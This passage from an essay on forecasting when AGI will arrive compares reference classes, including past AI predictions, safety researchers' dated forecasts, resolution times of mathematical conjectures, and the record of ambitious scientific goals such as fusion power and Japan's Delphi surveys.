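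The best-known study of AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), used a collection of 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute had found by searching the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor had given a range and the median expert's answer when the source was a survey. A survey of 63 researchers could therefore carry no more weight than one journalist's prediction.

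The predictions varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. The most common prediction was that AGI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which was the range given by 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert and 13 of the other 33. The distribution of the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much the same. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people predict that AGI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. They rejected this idea because only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy fell within five years of it.

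Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion, that experts did no better than non-experts, came from a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace showed that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had misread a column recording how each person arrived at a prediction, in which "expert authority" seems to have meant an appeal to expert intuition without giving further reasons. Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

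Sorting the predictions by who made them gives different results. The table combines Armstrong's new analysis, which Grace published, with medians and counts from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* and *Selection bias from optimistic experts*.

| Group | Number of predictions since 2000 | Median date of those predictions | Share of all the group's predictions 10–25 years ahead | Share more than 75 years ahead |
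|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The numbers are small, and people made the later predictions over at least twelve years, but the groups clearly differ. Every group except "others" still favors dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

Armstrong and Sotala also make a more general argument that doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Psychologists find that experts predict well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. AGI is a single event, and most people who predict it get no feedback. Armstrong and Sotala add that people are fairly good at predicting how long a known quantity of work will take and poor at predicting when somebody will have a new idea. Forecasters who expect AGI when computers reach the power of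 the brain assume, often without argument, that no new ideas are needed.

A count of failed predictions can't show whether predictions across the field tend to be too early, because until AGI exists, only those that were too early can fail. A prediction of 2150 can't be shown wrong yet, even if AGI arrives next year. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 23 people whose deadlines for AI passed unmet between 1950 and 2026, all but one of them too optimistic, but its selection is even more skewed because it includes only predictions that missed. Tasks that AI has already done are a better test because predictions about them can turn out too early or too late, as they did with chess and Go.

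### AI safety research as a class of projects

AI safety research is a poor reference class for AGI, although it is closer to AGI in subject than most AI research is, since much of it concerns systems that don't exist yet. The field is only a few decades old and was tiny for most of that time, and its researchers don't agree on which goals it has completed. Even if they did, the goals would be things like detecting when a model is lying, and the rate at which researchers achieve them would be weak evidence of when somebody will build a machine that can do any cognitive task.

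Most AI safety researchers aren't trying to build AGI. People worried about AGI's dangers founded several leading AI companies, but when those companies train more capable models they are doing AI research, and their successes and failures already belong to the AI research reference class. Safety research would also fit poorly into Davidson's formula, because a year spent making AI systems safer is not a trial that could have produced AGI, and some safety work is meant to slow AGI down.

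### What safety researchers predicted

The people in the field are another matter. Many of them have published dated forecasts, some detailed enough to check.

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Biological Anchors, was for years the most influential forecast. She used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, then projected when a developer could afford it. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of her contested assumptions have held up but that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible.

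Her date can't be scored yet, because 2050 is still to come. Critics who call it twenty years too late are comparing it with other forecasts. Her inputs can be checked, though, and according to the same retrospective, she was close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. Relying mainly on one study of an image-recognition task, she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Over ten years, that is the difference between a 14-fold improvement and a 59,000-fold one, approximately. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a discussion of Open Philanthropy's past views, one participant instead attributes the late date to her leaving out the help that AI would give to AI research. Both explanations imply that she underestimated the pace of progress.

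Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, wrote a story called "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It describes each year from 2022 onwards. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) checks 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, and its yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right and 7 wrong. The predictions were less accurate for later years, with seven of nine right for 2022, five of ten for 2023 and seven of sixteen for 2024.

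In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo discussed his other predictions. He had correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, groups of AI agents that check one another's work, and the arrival of useful AI assistants in 2026. He said he had kept asking what the obvious next step was, and had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. He had expected developers to create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web-research problems instead.

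He expected some developments too early and others too late. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that American restrictions on chip exports to China came in late 2022, though he had expected them in mid-2024, and that AI became good at Diplomacy three years before he expected. He predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026, but by his own account there were already billions. He expected the chip shortage to ease by 2024, but it got worse. He also expected AI propaganda to help split the internet into separate systems for liberals and conservatives, which didn't happen.

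Collier suggested that people who expect rapid AI progress underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo accepted this for chip factories but called the general claim a myth, since he had underestimated how quickly people would adopt AI. His examples are compatible with the narrower claim that he predicted things that required construction or political reorganisation too early, and widespread use of a product that people could open in a browser too late.

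His next scenario, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025 with several co-authors. In the scenario, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress through the end of 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. The best model scored 74.5% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue exceeded the prediction, reaching about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

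The 65% depends on several choices. Averaging the fifteen predictions individually would give 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the graders averaged by category. A graph they had published with the scenario also contained an error. Progress on the length of coding task that AI could manage was 66% of the pace on that graph but 104% of the pace on a corrected one. The graders were assessing their own predictions, although the result was unflattering and they published the data. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at between 70% and 90%. A prediction that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects in mid-2026 seemed not to have come true.

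The group's forecasts have also moved in both directions, shifting later during 2025 and then earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Full automation here means the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *AI 2027* also described faster progress than Eli Lifland, one of its authors, expected. His median for a slightly stronger coding milestone was 2030.

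Cotra has scored the forecasts she made in a December 2024 public survey about the coming year. Planned Obsolescence reports that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. The other respondents erred in the same way, predicting 88% on SWE-bench Verified when the result was 81%, and underestimating the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

In January 2026 she tried again with ten tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five by December and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. By mid-August she judged that AI had met two of the easier targets, solving the hardest Olympiad problem and playing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old. It had probably met a third by making a simple visual novel, and it was unclear whether it could plan a child's birthday party. Among the harder tasks, she called the result for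 a publishable mathematics paper ambiguous but felt that AI had met the target in spirit. She would not have been very surprised if AI also made a short film that could pass for a festival entry by the end of the year, but she thought organising a wedding was far off. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied about five successes by the end of the year, so the count by mid-August was unremarkable, although four months remained.

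These forecasts don't err consistently in one direction. Cotra's 2020 long-range forecast and her forecasts for 2026 look too late, *AI 2027* has so far been too early, and Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was too early on some developments and too late on others. None has proved decades too early, as Simon's and Minsky's forecasts did, but a forecast made in 2020 could not yet have done so.

### Who becomes a forecaster

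AI Impacts gives a reason to expect people in the field to predict AGI too soon, even if each of them reasons carefully. Someone who thinks AGI is near has more reason to work on it than someone who thinks it is centuries away, so people who join the field will be more optimistic, on average, than equally well-informed people who don't. Since most published predictions come from AI researchers, and many from AGI researchers, an average of published predictions will be too early.

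The same argument applies to AI safety, since a person who expects AGI in 2150 can reasonably leave work on its dangers to others. Median forecasts fit this pattern. AGI researchers expect AGI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who expect it several decades earlier than everyone else. AI Impacts treats these gaps as a rough upper limit on the selection bias.

But the gaps would also appear if people in the field knew more. Somebody who had studied neural networks closely in 2015 might have had good reasons to expect rapid progress, and joined the field because of them. Early attention to AGI can select for good judgement as well as enthusiasm. Selection also affects the group outside the field. If people who become convinced that AGI is near leave other work to join the field, the remaining economists and general forecasters will be too sceptical on average. AI Impacts acknowledges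 both possibilities, but thinks most of the bias lies with the insiders because they are the smaller group.

Comparing track records could help to separate bias from knowledge. In 2022, 33 superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting political questions, gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048 on one fairly undemanding definition. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that they had little expertise in AI and that their forecasts of how much computing power developers would use for training have already proved wrong. Outsiders therefore don't provide an unbiased standard for judging insiders. Cotra's 2020 report also fits poorly with the simple explanation that selection makes insiders too optimistic about progress, because Cotra belongs to the field most suspected of that optimism but assumed far too little progress in algorithms.

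The public record is itself selective. Another participant in the discussion of Open Philanthropy's views recalls a private talk in 2018 whose hosts took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that publicity would draw more people into building AGI. If that was common, published forecasts from those years put AGI later than people in the field privately expected. Kokotajlo's scenario has the opposite problem, because people still read it for how much of it came true and have forgotten less successful stories written at the same time. One good forecast picked out afterwards is weak evidence about his group. Sarma and colleagues find that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check how reliable its members' probabilities are.

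## Computer science and mathematics as reference classes

AGI may not exist yet because it needs an idea that nobody has had (Davidson's example is an algorithmic breakthrough). If so, the search for AGI resembles the search for a proof of a famous conjecture, and the time people took to solve other hard problems is a rough guide to how long AGI might take. Mathematics and theoretical computer science have many such problems, and most have a known date when they were posed and, if solved, a known solution date.

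### An invented figure for computer science

To show how a reference class leads to a first-trial probability, Davidson made up a statistic: researchers solve about 25% of hard computer science problems within 20 years. With one virtual success, N has to satisfy

20/(N + 19) = 1/4

and is therefore 61. After 64 failed years, a first-trial probability of 1/61 gives an 11% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 39% chance by 2100, which is above the top of Davidson's preferred range.

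He had no dataset of computer science problems and says plainly that the numbers are invented. The existing datasets cover mathematics, which partly overlaps with computer science. For instance, P versus NP belongs to both fields. It asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

Davidson adds that AGI may be more like a large collection of hard computer science problems than like any one of them. Suppose each problem has a first-trial probability of 1/61 and the problems are independent. The probability of AGI by 2100 then falls from 39% if it requires solving one problem to 32% for two, 14% for five and 3% for ten. Unlike in Davidson's own models with several goals, the difficulty of each problem here comes from the reference class, so every extra requirement makes AGI less likely.

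### How long conjectures stay open

Davidson had data for mathematics, collected by AI Impacts. According to Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, the group searched Wikipedia for conjectures in 2014, recorded when each was posed and resolved, and checked in 2020 which had changed status.

Conjectures that are still open are hard to count because nobody knows how long they will take to resolve. One posed in 1990 and still open in 2020 had lasted 30 years, but could last much longer. Leaving out such cases would make conjectures look easier to resolve than they are. Bergal used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical statistics, which counts each open conjecture for the time it has been observed.

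Suppose mathematicians solve one conjecture after 10 years and another after 40, while two others are still open at ages 20 and 60. One of the four is solved at year 10, so 75% remain open. Only two have a record that reaches year 40, and one of them is solved then, which halves the estimated share still open to 37.5%. Averaging only the two solved conjectures would have suggested that a typical one stays open for 25 years.

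An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the AI Impacts data closely. On this curve, about 0.59% of the remaining conjectures, or 1 in 170, are resolved each year. Times to resolution would vary widely, with about 6% of conjectures resolved within ten years and 31% still open after two centuries. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures proved since 1960. They include the Adams conjecture, which Daniel Quillen proved eight years after it was stated, and the Heawood conjecture, which took 78 years to prove.

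Davidson took 1/170 as the first-trial probability and got 6% for AGI by 2036 and 25% by 2100. This conversion is too cautious. In the data, half of all conjectures are resolved within 117 years, but his formula gives only a 41% chance of success in that time, because it lowers the annual chance after every failure and the exponential curve does not. Matching the half-life requires a first-trial probability of 1/118, which gives 31% by 2100. A fixed chance of 1/170 each year would give 38%, but Davidson has a good reason to lower the chance after each failure, since he doesn't know that AGI is as easy as a typical conjecture. So 31% is the fairest reading of this dataset, if one accepts the comparison at all.

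The sample may be biased in either direction. Bergal suspects that people remember old conjectures better if somebody solved them, which would make the rate look too high. But conjectures also become famous by resisting proof, which would make it look too low. Davidson correctly describes the sample as not explicitly selected for difficulty, but it may still favor hard conjectures, since one proved within a month is unlikely to get a Wikipedia page.

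### A second count

An earlier study used much the same material but got a different rate. It began with a 2010 *New Scientist* forecast, in which Arbesman and Courtland looked at how long 18 solved problems had taken and gave P versus NP roughly a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. Readers objected that the forecast was based only on solved problems.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried to get a better estimate of how long conjectures take to settle, using Wikipedia's list of about 160. They could date 144 of them, of which 60 were settled and 84 open. They also accounted for mathematicians posing about 2% more conjectures each year, which means that many open ones are recent. A constant 1% chance of a conjecture being settled each year fitted the data about as well as anything else they tried. Using 1% as the first-trial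 probability for AGI gives a 33% chance of AGI by 2100.

They then put the chance that P versus NP, which is still open, would be solved by 2024 at 41%. This looks like a mistake. A rate of 1% a year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem, to 2024. But when they were writing, the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, and the remaining 12 years at 1% give a chance of only 11%.

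Hisano and Sornette had little confidence in the rate they estimated. The number of mathematicians had grown with the population, their tools had changed, and the list was probably missing many conjectures that took only a few years or decades to prove. They concluded that the process was too unstable and the data too limited for a meaningful forecast.

### Good data about a different kind of problem

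Davidson considered the data on mathematical conjectures better than the data for any of his other reference classes, but he gave this class the least weight because he doubted that resolving a conjecture is much like developing AGI.

Mathematical conjectures provide good data largely because each is an exact statement that one valid argument can settle, but this also makes them a weak comparison for AGI. For example, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which computers can check proofs. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. Nobody could certify AGI that quickly, because people don't agree on what would count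 as AGI.

Conjectures can also turn out to be false, so mathematicians resolve them at a higher rate than they prove them. Hisano and Sornette counted disproofs as solutions, which was reasonable for their purposes, but a proof that AGI is impossible would not count as achieving AGI.

Joe Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed Davidson's report, agreed that AGI doesn't depend on resolving any conjecture. But he thought the chance of some other kind of breakthrough might matter a lot, and that the conjecture data were relevant to it. He added that this chance depends heavily on what counts as a breakthrough, so he had little confidence in any of the numbers.

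Halpern's point is a good reason to keep the class. If AGI needs a new idea, it helps to know that hard ideas have often taken decades and sometimes more than a century. But somebody who states a conjecture has already done part of the work by finding a precise question worth answering. Nobody has stated such a question for AGI, which may need several new ideas or none. If more computing power and better engineering are enough, the history of conjectures has little bearing on AGI.

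### The rate since 2025

All these rates describe mathematics done almost entirely by people. In 2026, AI systems, sometimes working with mathematicians, settled a series of problems that had been open for decades.

| Conjecture | Year posed | Settled | Years open | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture | 1946 | May 2026 | 80 | false |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | July 2026 | 87 | false |
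| Local smoothing conjecture | 1991 | October 2026 | 35 | true |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 2026 | 167 | true |
| VP ≠ VNP | 1979 | November 2026 | 47 | true |

The unit distance conjecture concerned how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Kucharski's *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* explains that an OpenAI model found arrangements with far more such pairs than Paul Erdős had thought possible. The local smoothing conjecture is about how sharply waves can focus, and the Riemann hypothesis is about how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. VP ≠ VNP is the closest of the five to Davidson's "hard computer science problem". Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) describes it as a version of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Proving it would not settle P ≠ NP.

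The ages of these problems are typical of famous conjectures, but solving all five within about six months is unusual. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart, with some ideas in common and differences at key steps. In September, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted about his progress with Alpöge on problems related to Navier–Stokes only hours before OpenAI announced its solution. Companies can time an announcement to answer a rival's, so the exact gaps mean little. But more than one group was making progress at once on problems that had been open for decades, which suggests a common cause.

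The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also came with little warning. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the problem. Three months later, Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had a proof.

Nobody can calculate a new rate from the table, because it lists only successes. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao warned that AI models were having "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". He thought the models were very good at finding the easy problems in long lists.

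*Mathematicians will soon be out of a job* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google project that counted its failures as well as its successes. Its system tried 353 open Erdős problems and solved nine (2.5%), including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The computing cost a few hundred dollars per problem. At AI Impacts' rate, all the world's mathematicians together would resolve about two of 353 conjectures a year. The comparison is loose, because many Erdős problems are obscure and people may have spent little time on them. The project also took place before the autumn's results, so the newest systems would probably have a higher success rate.

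### Forecasting with a rate that has changed

A historical rate is a good guide to the future only if conditions stay roughly the same. Hisano and Sornette worried about the gradual growth in the number of mathematicians. The arrival of AI systems that can do research is a much sharper change, so 1/170 is no longer a sensible estimate of the chance that a famous conjecture will be resolved next year.

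This could matter for AGI if AI can help find its missing idea. With N at 170 and no AGI by the end of 2026, the formula gives a 24% chance by 2100. That probability would rise to 38% if each year of research from 2027 were worth two of the old years, and to 61% if each were worth five. These multipliers are only illustrations, but they show that a change in the rate can matter more than the choice between 1/170 and 1/100.

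The full speed-up may not carry over from mathematics to AI research. A computer can check each attempt to prove a conjecture quickly and with near certainty, whereas a researcher with a new idea about general intelligence may need months and a large amount of computing power to find out whether it works. Progress in mathematics may also slow once AI has solved the problems that suit it best, although nobody considered the Riemann hypothesis easy. Kucharski argues that success in mathematics, which starts from axioms, will not amount to solving intelligence. He is right that a system could prove theorems brilliantly and still be unable to run a department. But this is a stronger objection to treating the proofs as AGI than to the idea that AI will speed up the research that leads to AGI.

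The proofs are also evidence about AI itself, which creates a risk of counting them twice. Suppose a forecaster starts at 24% and judges that the results of 2026 were three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2100 as if it isn't. Bayes' theorem raises the estimate to 48%. If the forecaster had already used the same results to justify counting each year as five, the starting point would be 61% and the answer 82%. Some of that increase might be legitimate, because a proof can be evidence both that research will go faster and that AI is closer to human ability. But the two overlap heavily, because much of the reason for thinking that AI is closer to AGI is that it can now come up with new ideas, which is also the reason for expecting faster research.

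The safest prior comes from a period when people did the mathematics. AI Impacts last updated its list in 2020, so its rate of 1/170 is suitable, whereas a version updated today would mix human and AI results. The forecaster can then count the 2026 proofs once, when updating the prior on evidence about AI.

Some of the credit still belongs to people. An internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP and wrote the paper, but MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search for that proof from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. The Riemann proof is good evidence of what a mathematician and an AI can do together, but somewhat weaker evidence of what the AI could have done alone.

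## The ambitious goals of scientific research as a reference class

The reference class that Davidson considers most informative consists of technologies that are "ambitious but feasible" and that a serious field of science or engineering is explicitly trying to build. These technologies resemble AGI more closely than mathematical conjectures do, but their history is much less well recorded.

### What belongs in the class

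Davidson explains the class in a supplement to his report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*. He calls a technology feasible if a large proportion of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within a few decades. He doesn't define "serious" and admits that such words are vague, but his evidence that AI research is serious is mostly about money and commitment. He cites a 2017 survey that found forty organisations working on AGI. One of them, DeepMind, had about 700 employees and spent $483 million on them in 2018.

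AGI passes the feasibility test because of surveys of AI researchers from 2017 onwards. Nobody had such surveys in 1956, so a first-trial probability that relies on them uses some later information. Davidson also points out that the human brain shows general intelligence to be possible, though he grants that it might have to be biological. An example in nature shows that a goal is physically possible, unlike a perpetual motion machine, but it gives little indication of how long the work will take. People watched birds for thousands of years before they could fly themselves, and the Sun runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody has yet turned into a commercial source of electricity.

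Expert opinion is also a weak filter because experts can be wrong about what is feasible. Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested another reference class, "crazy-hard ancient ambitions", which included immortality, soothsaying and turning lead cheaply into gold. None of these looks feasible today, but alchemists were the experts on metals in their time, and many thought they could make gold. A class of everything that experts of the time considered feasible would therefore include alchemy and its centuries of failure. It would also include flying to the Moon, another ambition on the reviewers' list, which people have achieved.

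### Davidson's list of successes

Davidson writes that, ideally, one would gather data on how often scientific fields reach their ambitious goals. He had no such data, so he listed some notable achievements to show how much research can do in a century. He does not claim the list is complete.

| Achievement | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of the fundamental forces except gravity | 1895, electron unknown | 1970, Standard Model of particle physics | 75 |
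| Nuclear energy | 1930, strong nuclear force unknown | 1945, atomic bomb | 15 |
| Classification of the elements | 1789, Lavoisier's textbook | 1871, Mendeleev's periodic table | 82 |
| Understanding of DNA | 1927, role in heredity unknown | 1957, relationship of DNA, RNA and proteins | 30 |
| Control of DNA | 1927 | 2020, rapid sequencing, synthesis and editing | 93 |
| Antibiotics | 1900, mostly folk remedies | 1962, most of today's classes on the market | 62 |
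| Flight | 1900, no powered aeroplane | 1969, Moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 |
| Computing | 1945, first general-purpose digital computer | 2015, 3 billion internet users | 70 |
| Solar power | 1881, first solar panel | 2017, 2.6% of the world's electricity | 136 |
| Electrification | 1880 | 1960, complete in Britain and America | 80 |
| Steam power | 1712, first commercial engine | 1860, 80% of American power | 148 |

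Davidson gives a mean of 78 years in the supplement and a median of 75 in his main report. The supplement lists ten examples and the main report mentions eleven. The dates reproduce both averages if DNA counts twice, as it does here, and the nuclear energy example ends with the bomb rather than the first nuclear power plant in 1951.

### Three first-trial probabilities

Davidson thinks a naive reading of the list, on which AGI might take about as long as these achievements did, would suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. His optimistic estimate is 1/50, for someone who thinks AGI is more like the achievements that took less time. His cautious estimate is 1/300. He sets a lower bound of 1/3000, because he considers it overconfident to give a serious field less than about a 3% chance of reaching a central aim in its first hundred years, or less than a 1% chance in its first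 thirty. He thinks the true bound is probably nearer 1/1000.

| First-trial probability | AGI within 30 years of 1956 | AGI within 100 years of 1956 | AGI by 2100, from the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 (optimistic) | 38% | 67% | 41% |
| 1/300 (cautious) | 9% | 25% | 18% |
| 1/3000 (lower bound) | 1% | 3% | 2.5% |

The lower bound gives some reason to doubt that AGI is a fantasy. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2100 at one in a thousand has to explain why AI research would be so much less successful than physics or medicine. But the list has little use beyond that, because a forecaster who accepts it could still choose almost any probability between 2.5% and 41%.

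Davidson gives four reasons for preferring the cautious estimate to a naive reading of the list:

- AGI may be more ambitious than anything on it.
- AGI may consist of thousands of specialised systems, and researchers might not finish building them all within a century.
- Fields that explore freely may achieve more than fields that fix a goal in advance.
- He chose the examples because they had succeeded.

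### What the dates measure

The 78-year figure depends heavily on the start and end dates chosen for each entry. Flight takes 69 years if it runs from 1900 to the Moon landing, but three if it ends with the Wright brothers in 1903. It takes 104 years if it runs from George Cayley's 1799 design for a fixed-wing aircraft to the Wrights. The atomic bomb takes less than seven years if its entry starts with the discovery of nuclear fission at the end of 1938.

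The entries for steam power, solar power and computing start with a machine that already worked, and electrification is also mostly a matter of spreading a working technology. An equivalent entry for AGI would run from the day somebody built one until most of the world was using it, whereas Davidson's definition requires only that AGI exist. These four entries average 109 years and the other seven average 61, so removing these four would make research look faster. They fit better in a separate class of inventions that changed whole economies.

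The discoveries have a different fault, which is that whoever compiles the list can choose as the end point whatever the field turned out to find, so the field always appears to succeed. Nobody in 1895 was trying to complete the Standard Model, for example, since nobody knew of most of the particles and forces it describes. AI researchers, by contrast, named their target at the start. The bomb is the clearest case on the list of a technology that people set out to build. It was also the quickest, at fifteen years, although the deliberate effort covered only the last few.

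Correcting the dates could therefore move the average either way. The absence of failures can only make it too short.

### Fusion and other unfinished efforts

Physicists have been trying to get useful power from controlled fusion since about 1950, slightly longer than AI researchers have been trying to build AGI. Fusion fits Davidson's class at least as well as AGI does, because it has a large professional field, an explicit goal and many experts who expect success within decades.

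Fusion power is still unfinished. Only one machine in the world has achieved net fusion energy, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a post on the blog of the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems. Net fusion energy means getting more energy out of the fusion reaction than goes into heating the fuel. A power station would also have to run all its own equipment and sell electricity at a price people would pay.

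Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects its demonstration machine, SPARC, to be the second to reach net energy. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, who described SPARC as "about 80% complete" in August 2026, and reports that experts disagree about how soon fusion could be a commercial product. Another company, Helion, plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028. TechSpot is sceptical of such promises in *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). The industry has raised $14.2 billion since 2021, but *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026) notes that the technology remains unproven at commercial scale.

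Davidson's list includes only successes, so it leaves out unfinished projects such as fusion power, however long people have worked on them. This makes ambitious research look quicker than it is, just as leaving out open conjectures makes mathematics look easier. If a fusion company sells electricity in 2035, someone could then add fusion to the list as a success that took about 85 years.

### Goals that experts listed in advance

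A fairer sample would start with goals that people wrote down before anyone knew the results, such as those in Japan's Delphi surveys. Since 1971, the Japanese government has surveyed experts about every five years on hundreds of possible developments in science and technology over the next thirty years. The experts answer, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. They gave most of these goals a date within a few decades, so the goals broadly meet Davidson's test of feasibility.

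At the end of 2009, panels of experts checked the first five surveys and found that about 70% of the goals had come true wholly or partly (Yokoo 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). Goals from older surveys were more likely to have come true in full, but the share that had not come true at all was about 30% however old the survey was. The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research institute, later checked 1,596 goals, mostly from two surveys around the turn of the century, and again found that about 70% had come true wholly or partly (未来工学研究所 2023, *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology*).

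The 70% is generous because it counts partial successes, a broad category. In 1992 the experts expected artificial intelligence to mimic the brain's thought processes by 2017. The panels judged this goal partly realised by the end of 2009, even though no AI system could then hold a sensible conversation. A partial success would not be AGI, so only full successes should count when estimating its probability.

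未来工学研究所's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results about twenty years after each survey. The last column below converts the share of fully realised goals into the first-trial probability that would give the same chance of success within twenty years.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Matching first-trial probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
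| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 1/52 |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 1/76 |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 1/81 |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 1/106 |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 1/181 |

The decline doesn't necessarily mean that research slowed down. The institute explains that later surveys included more goals about understanding something or bringing a technology into widespread use. Widespread use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so assessors often rated those goals as partly realised. The fully realised goals from 1992 were also rated highly for importance, whereas many of the most important goals from 1971 remained unrealised.

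Most of these goals, such as a worldwide hotel reservation system and better solar cells, were far smaller than AGI, so a first-trial probability for AGI should be lower than the ones in the table. Davidson's optimistic 1/50 is higher than all of them, which is a good reason to reject it as the probability someone should have assigned in 1956, before anyone knew how AI would develop.

The expected dates for some of the harder goals kept getting later. In 1977 the experts thought a practical way to stop cancer from spreading was 16 years away. In the 2009 survey they thought it was still about 14 years away. They had also expected an HIV vaccine by 2003 and the extensive industrial use of room-temperature superconductors by 2008, and neither existed at the end of 2009. Goals in energy and transport did worst overall.

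Experts could also be too pessimistic. Just before the cloning of Dolly the sheep was announced in February 1997, experts guessed that cloning livestock from body cells would take until 2015. Of the 46 life science goals that experts in the 1992 survey expected after 2010, 29 were at least partly realised by the end of 2009.

The surveys also offer some support for Davidson's worry about goals fixed in advance. Assessors cited an alternative technology as a reason for about 30% of the unrealised goals from 1987 and 1992. For example, the experts had wanted an international ISDN network, a digital form of the telephone system, in almost every country by 2004, but other technology overtook it. AI could similarly give people most of what they want from AGI without matching the best human at every task. Davidson replies that his definition is broad, which allows for unexpected designs but doesn't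 address the possibility that people lose interest in getting AI to do the last few tasks.

### How much the missing failures matter

Medicine provides a clearer example of the success rates researchers find when they count from the beginning. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) followed up 101 articles published in leading journals between 1979 and 1983, each clearly promising a new treatment or means of prevention. By October 2002, 27 of the technologies had reached a randomised trial, 19 had produced at least one favourable trial, and five were licensed for clinical use, only one of which doctors used extensively. Treatments tested on animals are approved at about the same rate. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions obtain regulatory approval for human applications* bases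 its figure on 281 therapies, examined more than ten years after the first animal experiment.

By 2002, the 101 findings had accumulated roughly 2,100 years since publication between them and led to five licensed treatments, or about one for every 400 years. A historian who looked only at those five would have estimated that a promising discovery needs a couple of decades, because none of them could have taken more than 23 years from publication. Some of the 2,100 years involved no work, since researchers drop ideas that disappoint them, but survivorship bias would still have made the historian's estimate far too optimistic.

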